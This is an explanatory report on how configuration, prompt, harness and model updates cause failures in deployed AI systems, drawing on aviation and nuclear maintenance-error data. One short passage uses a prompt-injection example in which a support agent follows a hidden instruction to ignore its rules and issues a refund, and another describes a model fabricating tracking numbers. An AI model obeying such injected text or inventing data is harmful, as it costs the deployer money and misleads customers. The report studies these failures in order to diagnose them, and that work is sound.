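# Maintenance, configuration and update errors as a cause of failures in deployed AI systems

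## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and when a change is to blame

A deployed AI system is one that people already use. The companies that run such systems usually keep changing them after release by rewording instructions, adjusting settings, replacing data files, training models further or swapping one model for another. Occasionally, one of these changes breaks something that used to work. Engineers have long classed such problems under maintenance. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 vocabulary for reliable computing by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, counts every modification of a system during its use as maintenance, including improvements as well as repairs. By that definition, rewording a chatbot's instructions is maintenance.

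A *change-induced failure* is one that would not have occurred, or would have been much rarer, without a particular change to a working system. To apply this definition, we need to know what people can change in such a system and how to tell whether a given change caused the failure.

### The layers of a deployed system

This section uses the example of an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances and runs a customer-service assistant. Customers type questions, and the assistant looks up orders, quotes the returns policy and issues refunds of up to £100. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that builds a model into a product. Another company, the *provider*, supplies the language model, runs it on its own machines and charges the shop for each request. The frequencies below are also invented.

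| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model | The provider; also the shop, if it pays for *fine-tuning* (further training on its own examples) | Every few months |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message | The shop's product team | Weekly |
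| Settings | Values sent with each request, such as reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) and maximum reply length | The shop's engineers; the provider, through its defaults | Monthly |
| Harness | The software around the model that manages its context, memory and tools, here the order lookup and the refund function | The shop's engineers | Several times a week |
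| Content filters | Separate checks that block unwanted text on its way in or out | The provider, and the shop for its own rules | Monthly, or overnight after a complaint |
| Input data files | The returns policy, price list and product manuals | Shop staff, often outside engineering | Daily |
| Request routing | Software that decides which model answers which request | The shop or the provider | Every few weeks |
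| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model | The provider | At any time, often without notice |

Although written in prose, a system prompt works like a settings file. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, and sorted their words by function with a simple and rather noisy classifier. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. Anthropic itself had published 12 dated versions of the prompt for its Claude Sonnet models. Successive versions differed by an average of 1,319 added or removed words, with a replaced word counted twice. That is a substantial change, since the five published Claude prompts that the study examined most closely are about 3,000 words each.

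A change to routing can be even smaller. With *LLMRouter* (2026), a software library for building routers, a developer lists the candidate models in a short configuration file, and adding one takes little more than its address and price. An edit of a few lines can therefore change which model responds to customers. Staff who update a document such as a price list may not think they are changing an AI system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists major updates to the document collection, along with new model versions and new prompt templates, as reasons to rerun the tests.

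The provider's layers are the hardest for the shop to see. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how a provider can change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the endpoint, the address where the deployer sends requests, stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists less obvious changes, including quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), a different choice of chip, and compiler optimisations.

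It is hard to know from outside how often deployed AI systems change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides one useful measurement. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word of its reply. They flagged 37 sudden shifts, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The threshold for a flag was high, so the figure leaves out small changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip. The rate also varied a lot by provider, with 19 OpenAI endpoints showing no shifts.

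The layers also differ in how easily anyone can inspect or undo a change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on AI agents in credit processing, points out that an engineer can compare two versions of a harness line by line, log the difference and restore the old one. A weight update does not break down into named edits. Anyone with a copy of the old weights can reload them, but nobody can remove only the objectionable part of an update.

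### Errors, failures and their neighbours

A *maintenance error* is a mistake made while inspecting, repairing, adjusting or updating a system, rather than while designing or operating it. *An overview of human factors in aviation maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) includes both tasks done wrongly and tasks left out. The shop would make an error of commission by pasting the new returns policy over the wrong file, and an error of omission by forgetting to paste it anywhere.

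A *configuration error* is a wrong value in the settings, files or defaults that control how a system behaves without changing its code or weights. Avižienis and colleagues call it a reconfiguration fault when a change to a running system introduces the wrong value. A wrong value can still be valid. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) studies valid settings that make a system perform badly in production. For example, a reply limit of 80 words would pass a format check but cut the shop's refund instructions off halfway.

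An *update error* is a mistake in preparing or installing a new version of a component, including installing a fault-free version alongside something incompatible with it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies incidents at Microsoft and lists configuration updates separately from plain misconfiguration. In the update cases, a change to one component conflicts with another that depends on it, or one version of a configuration overrides another.

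"Maintenance error", "configuration error" and "update error" all name mistakes, while "change-induced failure" names an effect, which can occur without a mistake. For example, a provider may release a better model after careful testing, and a shop's assistant that runs on it may then write order numbers in a format that the refund function rejects. That is a change-induced failure, though it would be odd to call anyone careless. Many maintenance errors, in turn, never cause a failure. In this report, "blaming" a change means identifying it as a cause of the failure, without judging the person who made it.

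Several other problems look similar to the customer. If the shop's assistant has never been able to handle an order with two delivery addresses, it has a design flaw that has been there since the first release. If a customer pastes in a 300-page manual and complains that the answer is slow, that is misuse. Deliberate attack is slightly harder to classify, because a saboteur who edits the system prompt does cause a failure through a change. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious from non-malicious faults by the objective of the person responsible, and it makes sense to do the same here because sabotage calls for different defences.

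*Drift* occurs when the world changes but the system stays the same. For example, the shop starts selling gas hobs, customers start asking about gas safety, and an assistant that nobody has changed begins to give poor answers. The term is confusing because Chishti and colleagues use "behavioral drift" for the effects of silent updates by a provider. Under the definitions above, a silent update is a change because somebody made it, even if the shop didn't know about it.

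System prompts are prone to true drift because they contain many details that go out of date. In one leaked prompt of 34,900 words, Patsakis and colleagues counted 922 dates, links, version numbers and model names. Most were repeats, but they included 15 different model names, any of which can become wrong even if nobody edits the prompt.

### Replaying the failure

A failure that follows a change may not have been caused by it. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 60 days, but its AI assistant refuses to let a customer return a toaster bought 45 days earlier. The product team edited the system prompt the day before the refusal, so the edit is suspected. Ordinary software testing relies on the same inference, blaming a change when a test that passed before it fails after it. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) explains that this inference can be wrong because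 some tests are "flaky" and fail occasionally regardless of what has changed.

Nearly every test of a language model is flaky, meaning that it can pass on one run and fail on the next. Chauvin and colleagues divide the causes into intended and unintended. The intended cause is that the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The unintended cause is that the probabilities vary between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches, where other customers' requests affect the arithmetic, and may send the next request to a different chip. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not make a hosted model repeatable, as Shah (2026) also notes in *Causal Agent Replay*. A refusal might come from a real defect, an unlucky draw, something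 in the environment, or a mixture of these, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that developers often cannot tell which.

Repeating the run many times and comparing rates avoids this problem, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, recommends doing so. The shop restores the 10 May version alongside the current one and sends the toaster message to each version 200 times, with the same order record and policy file. It leaves the original refusal out of the count because that refusal is the reason it chose this message to test.

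Suppose the old version refuses in 4 of 200 runs (2%) and the new one in 46 of 200 (23%). The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 27. If all 400 runs were divided at random into two equal groups, each would get about 25 of the 50 refusals, give or take 3, and a split of 46 to 4 would almost never occur. The edit is therefore to blame for about 42 of the new version's 46 refusals, since about 4 would have happened anyway.

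One replay of each version would have been nearly useless. At these rates, the old version accepts and the new version refuses in only 0.98 × 0.23, or about 23%, of single comparisons. The same pattern can also appear when the edit had no effect on the refusal rate. If both versions refuse 20% of the time, it appears in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comparisons.

The size of the increase matters as well as its reliability, because the definition depends on whether the failure would have been *much* rarer without the change. If the rate had risen from 20% to 23%, enough runs would show a real effect, but 20 of every 23 refusals would have happened without the edit. Rare failures take many runs to judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 3,000 runs of each version.

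Published work does not always meet this standard. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on a series of Claude models, three to five times each. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint that the provider had made an unannounced change. That is possible, but chance is also a good explanation, because a model that fails one time in five still produces five clean runs in a row about a third of the time.

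Replay also requires keeping everything except the suspected change fixed, which takes extra software when the assistant calls tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run at every point where something unpredictable enters, such as a model reply or a tool result. It then replays some of those points from the recording and runs the rest live with the new code. The choice of what to run live is important. When Chawla and Koul planted faults in the safety checks around an agent's tools, tests of this kind caught every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that replayed everything from the recording caught none.

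Shah's method looks for the step at which a run went wrong. In the example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules, decides to grant a refund, and then issues it. The payment step only carries out the earlier decision. The method resamples each step many times and looks for the last one at which a new sample can still lead to a good outcome. It can also switch to another model from a chosen step onward, which is a small-scale comparison of old and new. So far, the validation covers only artificial cases with known answers.

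All of this is possible only if the old version still exists. If the provider has replaced it, the shop has only its logs and perhaps a detection test like the one Chauvin and colleagues ran. Such a test can show that the model behind the endpoint has changed, but not that the change made the assistant refuse the toaster.

Few teams will run 400 replays while customers wait, so most *roll back* (return the system to an earlier version) and investigate later. Chen and colleagues describe this as a common and efficient remedy for incidents triggered by a change. If the failures stop after a rollback, that is evidence that the change caused them. It is weaker evidence than a replay provides, because the customers and the load are no longer the same, and about a fifth of the serious incidents in the Microsoft data cleared up by themselves. A rollback also doesn't recover refunds that the assistant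 has already paid.

### Four hard cases

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause failures when combined. The product team edits the prompt so that the assistant takes the return period from the first table in the policy file. In the same week, another team adds a table to the top of that file showing a 14-day return period for business customers. In 200 runs of each combination, the assistant wrongly refuses returns 4 times with neither edit, 5 times with only the prompt edit, 3 times with only the file edit, and 82 times with both.

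Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, calls this interference and looks for the smallest set of changes such that removing any one of them makes the program work again. Here that set contains both edits. Each edit meets the definition of blame, since the failure would have been much rarer without it, and undoing either one fixes the problem. If the responsibility must be divided, the Shapley value, which Shah uses for steps in a run, averages each edit's contribution over the two orders in which the edits could have been made. The prompt edit adds 1 refusal if it comes first and 79 if it comes second, for an average of 40. The file edit changes the count by −1 if it comes first and adds 77 if it comes second, for an average of 38, and the two averages sum to the whole excess of 78.

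Finding a pair of edits that cause a failure only in combination takes more tests than finding a single faulty edit. Zeller's halving procedure finds one faulty change among eight in five tests, and it takes seven in his example of a faulty pair. The procedure assumes that each test gives a definite answer. When outputs are random, each test becomes a batch of runs, so seven tests of 200 runs each require 1,400 runs.

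A failure can also come from an update that nobody made. Suppose the shop cuts its return period to 30 days on 1 June, but no one edits the policy file and the assistant keeps promising 60 days. The system has no older version to replay for comparison, and the failure is not change-induced. It counts as drift in the assistant, but it is also a maintenance error by the staff, an omission in the sense of both Hobbs and Avižienis and colleagues. The useful comparison is between the current system and a copy with the missing update applied. Cases like this should be included in a tally of maintenance errors, although a tally of change-induced failures will miss them.

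*An old fault that new traffic exposes.* If the order lookup takes more than five seconds, the harness continues without the order details and the model guesses. For months the lookup takes one second. Then a November sale brings ten times the usual traffic, the lookup takes eight seconds, and customers receive confident but wrong answers about their deliveries. Chen and colleagues mention such fixed limits, on waiting times and prompt length, that cause no trouble until traffic surges.

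The five-second limit is a *latent fault*, one that is present but does no visible harm until a later condition triggers it. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults "dormant", and *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) treats the two words as equivalent. The survey defines a fault's latency as the time between its arrival and the resulting error. Settings that control what happens when something else breaks are especially prone to latent faults. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) point out that many systems do not need such settings at start-up and so do not check them then.

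Suppose the shop also edited its prompt in October, and a replay under sale conditions shows that the versions from before and after the edit fail equally often. Then the edit did not cause the failures, and rolling it back would not fix them. The replay has to reproduce the sale conditions as well as the message, because neither version would fail under ordinary load. If the time limit was there at launch, it is a design flaw and no change is to blame. If an engineer cut it from twenty seconds to five in March, that change caused the November failure, with a latency of eight months.

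An update can reveal a tendency the model already had. When the order lookup finds nothing, the provider's model tends to make up a tracking number. The original harness sent a fixed apology instead. Customers found the apology irritating, so a new version of the harness leaves it out. Replies with invented tracking numbers then rise from 1 in 200 to 30 in 200.

The failure is change-induced, even though the model was in a sense at fault all along. Avižienis and colleagues locate a failure at the point where the service reaches its user, and almost no customer had received a false number before the update. The tendency in the weights is the latent fault that the update activated. Rolling back the harness protects customers within minutes, but the fault remains and a later edit could activate it again. If the update had merely added a log that counted false numbers customers were already getting,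 the failures would not be change-induced, because the update would have changed the shop's knowledge of the failure rate but not the rate itself.

The cause of a failure is harder to identify when the update changes the model's weights. After a harness edit, the operator can run the old model under the new harness and observe the tendency to fail directly. After fine-tuning, a replay can show that the failure rate rose, but not whether the training created the tendency or removed something that had been holding it back.

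## What aviation and nuclear power have measured about maintenance errors

Aviation and nuclear power have collected judgements for decades about whether faulty maintenance helped to cause accidents, and few other industries have comparable records. Accident investigators base these judgements on wreckage, maintenance logs and interviews, because they can't repeat a crashed helicopter's flight without its last repair. An operator who has kept the old version of a chatbot can run it beside the new one and compare them.

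### US helicopter accidents

Saleh, Tikayat Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents*, examined how many accidents maintenance causes and how soon they follow it. US civil helicopters, excluding experimental and home-built aircraft, had 1,628 accidents from 2005 to 2015. For 698 of these (43%), the records gave the flight hours since the last maintenance or inspection. The researchers read all 698 reports and sorted them by the causes that federal investigators had found. Pilot error accounted for 62% and faulty maintenance or inspection for 14% (98 accidents). The investigators could not explain 15%, and wear, fatigue and corrosion accounted for most of the remainder.

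Saleh and colleagues treat 14% as a lower bound, because a fire can destroy the evidence and most helicopters carry no flight recorder. They think the true figure is closer to 21%. That would require nearly half of the unexplained accidents to be maintenance accidents, compared with about one in six of the explained ones. If the unexplained accidents had the same mix of causes as the others, maintenance would account for between 16% and 17% of all accidents.

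The true figure could also be lower because of the missing records. Nobody knows why 930 reports lack the flight hours, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 698 are a fair sample. Investigators may be more likely to record the hours when they suspect a mechanic. In the extreme case that none of the 930 accidents involved maintenance, the 98 known cases would make up only 6% of the total.

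Maintenance can account for a large share of accidents even when the risk per job is low. Saleh and colleagues estimate that US helicopters go through about 50,000 maintenance and inspection jobs a year and that 20 to 30 of these lead to an accident, or 4 to 6 in every 10,000. Accident data also leave out the crashes that maintenance prevents. Hobbs points out that complex equipment would soon become dangerously unreliable without maintenance.

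### What mechanics get wrong

In 57% of the helicopter cases, someone had put a part back incorrectly or incompletely. In another 35%, someone had skipped a required task, and in 3% they had used the wrong part. Most of the reassembly errors involved small fasteners such as nuts, bolts and safety wire. Before a crash in Tucson in 2010, for example, a technician replaced part of an engine's fuel system, probably tightened the nuts only by hand, and inspected his own work. Vibration unscrewed the nuts, the engine lost its fuel supply after about an hour of flight, and three people died.

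In *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance*, the opening chapter of their handbook on the subject, Reason and Hobbs explain why reassembly is harder than disassembly. They imagine a bolt that holds eight different nuts. A mechanic can take the nuts off in only one order, and each step makes the next one obvious. But the nuts can go back on in 40,320 orders, and only one is right. Nothing on the bolt shows which, so the mechanic has to remember the order or look it up.

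Other collections of errors give a similar picture, although their categories differ. *Maintenance Error*, from the online aviation-safety library SKYbrary, reports that among cases from a group of UK maintenance organisations, 39% were installation errors, 16% damage through inattention, 12% poor inspection and 11% failure to follow the approved instructions. *Human factors in airline maintenance* (1997), by the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, cites a 1993 Boeing analysis of 122 maintenance occurrences, in which 56% were omissions, 30% incorrect installations and 8% wrong parts. The two rankings differ partly because their categories overlap. A mechanic who leaves out a locking pin has made both an omission and an installation error, and each organisation has its own rule for which label to use.

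The same errors also tend to recur. Interviewers for the Bureau's study collected reports of 86 incidents from aircraft maintenance workers. Reason and Hobbs report that the workers recognised more than half of these incidents as having happened before, and usually expected them to happen again. They conclude that certain tasks and working conditions lead different people to make the same mistake.

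### Nuclear power stations

Reason and Hobbs also compare four surveys of events at nuclear power stations, three from the United States and one from Japan. Maintenance, calibration and testing accounted for 42% to 65% of the human performance problems. Normal operation accounted for 8% to 30%, and abnormal or emergency operation for 1% to 8%. In three of the four surveys, maintenance errors made up more than half of the root causes of potentially serious events.

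These percentages are much higher than the helicopter figure, partly because they are shares of human performance problems, whereas Saleh and colleagues calculated a share of all accidents, including those with purely mechanical causes. The percentages also don't account for how much maintenance and operating work the staff did. If a station's employees do far more maintenance tasks than operating tasks, maintenance will produce more errors even at the same error rate per task.

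The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) examines 48 safety-significant events individually. Human performance played a role in 37 of them, and the review identified 270 human errors in those 37, or about seven per event. There were four times as many latent errors, whose effects stay hidden until something else goes wrong, as errors made while responding to the event. Maintenance errors appeared in 76% of the 37 events, design errors in 81% and operating errors in 54%.

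In the more recent *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied 190 Chinese reports from 2007 to 2020 and found latent errors in 92% of the events and active errors in 53%. Events with latent errors became less common as plants got older, possibly because staff gradually found the faults left over from construction and early operation. Neither study's figure for latent errors measures maintenance alone. The Idaho figure, for instance, also includes design mistakes and failures to correct known problems.

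### Why the published shares differ so much

Published estimates of the share of commercial aviation accidents due to maintenance range from under 3% to over 25%. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation cites Boeing figures in which maintenance was the "primary cause factor" in 5.9% of accidents that destroyed an airliner, and flight crew actions were in more than 70%. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted accidents in which an event caused by maintenance started the chain of events leading to the accident, and found 24 out of 93 (26%) in 2003.

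Suppose a mechanic leaves a valve in the wrong position and the crew then misreads the warning light. An analyst who must name one primary cause will probably choose the crew, because their mistake came last and they could have saved the aircraft. An analyst who lists contributing factors will name both. The percentages for primary causes therefore add up to 100%, while those for contributing factors can add up to much more. In the Idaho study, the percentages for the six categories of error add up to 320%.

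In the Boeing data that the Bureau reproduces, maintenance and inspection problems were linked to 1,481 deaths on board airliners between 1982 and 1991, second only to flying a working aircraft into the ground (2,169). A cause of relatively few accidents can rank high by deaths if some of those accidents involve large, full aircraft.

Khan, Ayiei and colleagues (2020), in *A Preliminary Investigation of Maintenance Contributions to Commercial Air Transport Accidents*, identified maintenance as a contributor in 35 of 1,277 accidents since 2008, or 2.8%. They searched accident summaries in an online database for words such as "maintenance" and "incorrectly installed". The search would have missed any case whose summary left out the mechanic's role, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

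*A Quantitative Study of Aircraft Maintenance Accidents in Commercial Air Transport* (Wild, 2023) covers 358 maintenance accidents from the same database over a longer period. Maintenance accidents rose from 1.3% of all accidents in 1941–1997 to 3.8% in 1998–2019, but their number per kilometre flown halved about every 28 years. Both results can be true if other kinds of accident declined faster, so the rising share does not mean that maintenance got worse.

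Other figures use different denominators. SKYbrary attributes up to 20% of in-flight engine shutdowns to maintenance errors, whereas Reason and Hobbs describe such errors as usually the primary cause of shutdowns. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation counts reports per flight movement. Its *Aircraft maintenance* (2025) shows a rise from 1.3 maintenance incidents per 10,000 movements in 2021 to 2.5 in 2023, while the average severity fell. Staff may have started to report more minor problems, or minor errors may have become more common.

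### How failure rates change with time

The *failure rate* at a given age describes how likely an item is to fail in the next hour if it has survived so far. If f(t) is the share of all items that fail per hour at age t, and R(t) is the share still working at that age, the failure rate is h(t) = f(t)/R(t). Engineers traditionally drew this rate as a *bathtub curve*, which starts high, drops to a flat bottom, and rises again as parts wear out. The high part at the start is the *early-failure period*, also called infant mortality.

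The failure rate can drop even if no item improves. Suppose 5% of overhauls leave a pump with a loose nut. Pumps with loose nuts run for 10 hours on average before they fail, and sound pumps run for 1,000. Right after the overhaul, the failure rate across all pumps is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 per hour, or about 6 failures per 1,000 hours. Fifty hours later, nearly all the pumps with loose nuts have failed, and the rate among the pumps still running is about 1 per 1,000 hours.

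*Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report by Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap for the US Department of Defense, drew on airline failure records and found that many components were no more likely to fail as they got older. This challenged the airlines' earlier assumption that most parts wear out and that more frequent overhauls would make aircraft more reliable. NASA's maintenance guide for its own buildings and equipment (2008) lists figures from United Airlines alongside those from two later studies. The percentages are shares of the components each study examined.

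| How the failure rate changes with age | United Airlines, 1968 | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub: high at first, then flat, then wear-out | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Rises gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low at first, then rises quickly to a steady level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Roughly constant | 14% | 15% | 42% |
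| High at first, then constant or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

At United, 89% of the components fell into the last three rows, which show no marked wear-out. Once the failure rate levels off, an old part that still works is about as likely to fail as a younger one, so overhauling it at a fixed age has little or no benefit. NASA notes that scheduled overhauls often even raise the overall failure rate by starting a new early-failure period in a system that had been stable.

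The percentages count components, so they do not measure the share of failures or accidents that came from wear. Airlines also used to remove many parts at a fixed age, so their records do not cover how those parts would have behaved later. But SUBMEPP, the US Navy office that plans submarine maintenance, reached a similar conclusion with newer data. Most of the components studied in its *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* showed no relationship between overhaul time and reliability.

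Navy equipment was more likely than airline equipment to wear out, which SUBMEPP attributes partly to corrosion at sea, and less likely to have an early-failure period (32% in the 1982 study, against 72% at United). The Navy tests its equipment thoroughly and runs it in before putting it into service, so many early failures occur during this trial and do not appear in the service records.

### Counting the hours at risk

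About a third of the 98 helicopter maintenance accidents happened in the first ten flight hours after the work. Saleh and colleagues give the figure as 31% in their abstract and conclusion but 34% in their results. About half happened within 20 hours, and a quarter happened after more than 60. In one of the later cases, a bearing that a repair shop had installed without grease failed after 141 hours.

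Accidents of every kind were also concentrated soon after inspections, with 21% of all 698 occurring in the first ten flight hours. Many US helicopters need an inspection every 100 flight hours. If they always flew the full 100 hours between inspections and accidents were equally likely at any time, only 10% would occur in the first ten. The observed share is about twice that, but this doesn't by itself show that maintenance doubles the risk, because the 10% figure assumes that no helicopter is inspected early.

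The problem is exposure, the amount of flying in each period. Every interval between inspections includes its first ten hours, but not every interval reaches its hundredth, because an annual inspection or other work can start a new interval sooner. At a constant accident rate, the share of accidents expected in the first ten hours is ten divided by the average interval length in hours, provided that no interval is shorter than ten hours. Saleh and colleagues assume 12,000 helicopters that each fly 300 hours a year, and about 50,000 maintenance jobs. These figures give an average interval of 72 hours and an expected share of 14%. If the average were 48 hours, the expected share would be 21%, and there would be no excess.

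Accidents unrelated to maintenance give a better estimate of how much of the flying took place in the first ten hours, since pilots should make mistakes at about the same rate in any hour. Subtracting the maintenance accidents from the total leaves 600 others, about 19% of which happened in the first ten hours. If 19% of the flying also took place then, maintenance accidents were about twice as frequent per flight hour in the first ten hours as they were later. With the 10% figure, the estimate would be more than four times as frequent.

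The early-failure period therefore looks real but smaller than it appears in the raw numbers. Its size is uncertain, because the gap between 19% and 31% or 34% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The 600 other accidents include the unexplained ones, and if some of those were caused by maintenance, the comparison understates the effect. But investigators may have recorded the flight hours more often when a mechanic had just worked on the aircraft, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

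Reason and Hobbs report that 56% of forced outages at coal-fired power stations occur less than a week after a planned or maintenance shutdown. Here too, how much this shows about maintenance depends on how often the stations shut down. The figure is far above what chance would produce if stations typically run for six months between shutdowns, since the first week is then only 4% of their running time, but hardly above it if they shut down for maintenance every fortnight, when the first week is half.

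### What is different about AI systems

The weights of a language model do not wear out. They are numbers in a file, and an operator can check that the file is intact by comparing a short code computed from it with the original one. The chips that run the model do age, but the operator can replace them and load the same weights. An unchanged model can still give worse answers because the world has changed (drift), so there are good reasons to update an AI system. But an update made only because the model is old carries the risk of an overhaul without the usual benefit of restoring worn parts.

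Copies of a model are also exact, which changes how failures are distributed. Suppose mechanics service 12,000 helicopters separately, and each job has a 5 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. About six helicopters will crash. If every helicopter instead receives the same software update, which has a 5 in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that crashes any helicopter running it, the expected number of crashes is still six. But most likely none will crash, and there is a 5 in 10,000 chance that all 12,000 will. Exact copying also makes testing more informative. A test of one copy of a model applies to every copy with the same settings and surrounding software, whereas a trial run of one pump reveals little about whether another has a loose nut.

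The failure rate of the pumps fell because the badly assembled ones dropped out, but this can't happen when all copies of an AI system share the same fault. If an update makes an assistant fail on 1 request in 10,000, it will keep failing at that rate until someone fixes it or the requests change. An early-failure period after an AI update would therefore mainly reflect how quickly people notice and correct problems.

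Reassembly errors, the largest category of helicopter maintenance error, have no close equivalent in model weights, because an engineer can restore an old model by loading the whole file. The other categories have closer equivalents. Staff can forget to update a returns policy, just as a mechanic can forget to grease a bearing, and they can load the wrong version of a file, much as a mechanic can fit the wrong part.

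The exposure problem also applies to AI systems, and it is worse for those that change often. Suppose the engineers at the kitchen-appliance shop update the harness at noon every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Then 72 of the 168 hours in a week, or 43%, fall in the 24 hours after an update. With steady traffic, about 43% of the assistant's failures would occur in those hours even if the updates caused none of them.

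## How knowledge is lost between automated systems and their maintainers

A mechanic's mistake reaches a pilot through a *handoff*, the point at which someone who has changed a system returns it to automatic operation or to other people who rely on it. A mechanic who signs an aircraft's log hands the aircraft off to the next crew. An engineer who changes a chatbot's settings and lets it go on answering customers also makes a handoff, although nobody receives it in person.

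A person who changes a system knows which switches they moved and which tests they skipped. Some of this knowledge reaches the next user through notes, labels and conversation, and the rest is lost. Official investigators documented this loss in detail in two air crashes and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

### Helios Airways 522

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways left Larnaca for Athens, failed to pressurise, and flew on autopilot until its fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. *Aircraft Accident Report* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigators (AAIASB), places a cockpit switch at the start of the sequence of events. When the switch is on AUTO, a computer opens and closes the valve that lets air out of the cabin, and when it is on MAN (manual), the valve stays where it is until a pilot moves it.

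Early that morning a ground engineer had checked a rear door for leaks by pressurising the parked aircraft, which required setting the switch to MAN. He found no leak and recorded the test in the log, but did not mention the switch. He later told investigators that he had returned it to AUTO. They concluded that it had probably stayed on MAN, because a memory chip recorded manual mode during the flight and the pilots had no reason to select it. Boeing's procedure for the test ended with an instruction to put the aircraft "back to its initial condition" and listed three actions, none of which involved the switch.

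The computer could not correct the mistake, because manual mode gives pilots control of the valve. The pilots could see a green light marked MANUAL, and three routine checks should have drawn their attention to it. One was a preflight procedure, typically of 40 to 80 actions, that pilots perform from memory. The other two were checklists that covered air conditioning and pressurisation in a single line. Before engine start, pilots answered that line with a reply ending in "set", which covered eight earlier actions. Many pilots told the investigators informally that they gave this reply after checking only the altitude settings.

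Boeing had recently rewritten the line in the after-take-off checklist, and Helios had not adopted the new version. The missed update probably made no difference, because the new wording covers the air supply switches but not the mode switch.

About five minutes after take-off, a horn warned that the cabin air was getting too thin. The same horn sounds on the ground when an aircraft is not set up correctly for take-off, and the pilots reacted as if it were that warning. The captain radioed the airline and eventually reached the engineer who had done the leak test, the only person with a reason to suspect the switch. The engineer asked him to confirm that it was on AUTO, but the captain, who was asking where to find the circuit breakers for some cooling fans, left it on MAN. Lack of oxygen may already have impaired his thinking, and the radio calls stopped about 13 minutes after take-off.

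The maintenance error was leaving the switch on MAN. Three design flaws kept the error hidden: the procedure was vague, the indicator light was a green that didn't suggest a problem, and the same horn was used for two different warnings. Ending the procedure with a step that named the switch would probably have prevented the accident, and Boeing added one within seven weeks. Boeing declined to change the colour of the light, arguing that pilots might mistake a new colour for a sign of another failure.

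### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a series of handoffs over the preceding year involving an angle-of-attack sensor. This sensor is a small vane on the nose that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

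In November 2017 Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, overhauled the sensor and most likely calibrated it 21 degrees wrong. The shop's measuring instrument had a switch for relative or absolute angles. On the relative setting, the instrument could introduce an error during calibration and keep it from showing up in the final test. The shop had no written instruction about the switch. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted the instrument anyway, then revoked the shop's repair certificate in October 2019, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

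An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor the day before the crash to fix a recurring fault in the captain's instruments. The installation test involved moving the vane to three positions and comparing the readings with permitted values. The engineer reported that the sensor had passed but wrote down no readings, although the maintenance company required them, and supplied photographs that turned out to show a different aircraft. Boeing and US investigators later tried the test on a sensor they had deliberately set 33 degrees out, and it failed the test. KNKT concluded that the test would also have caught an error of 21 degrees, but could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

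The engineer told the next captain that the sensor was a replacement and had passed its test. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, a stall warning shook the captain's control column for about 96 minutes and the nose kept pitching down. The pitching came from MCAS, software that Boeing added to the MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS moved the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high, and it read one sensor at a time without comparing it with the other. The pilots stopped the pitching by switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail, and landed safely.

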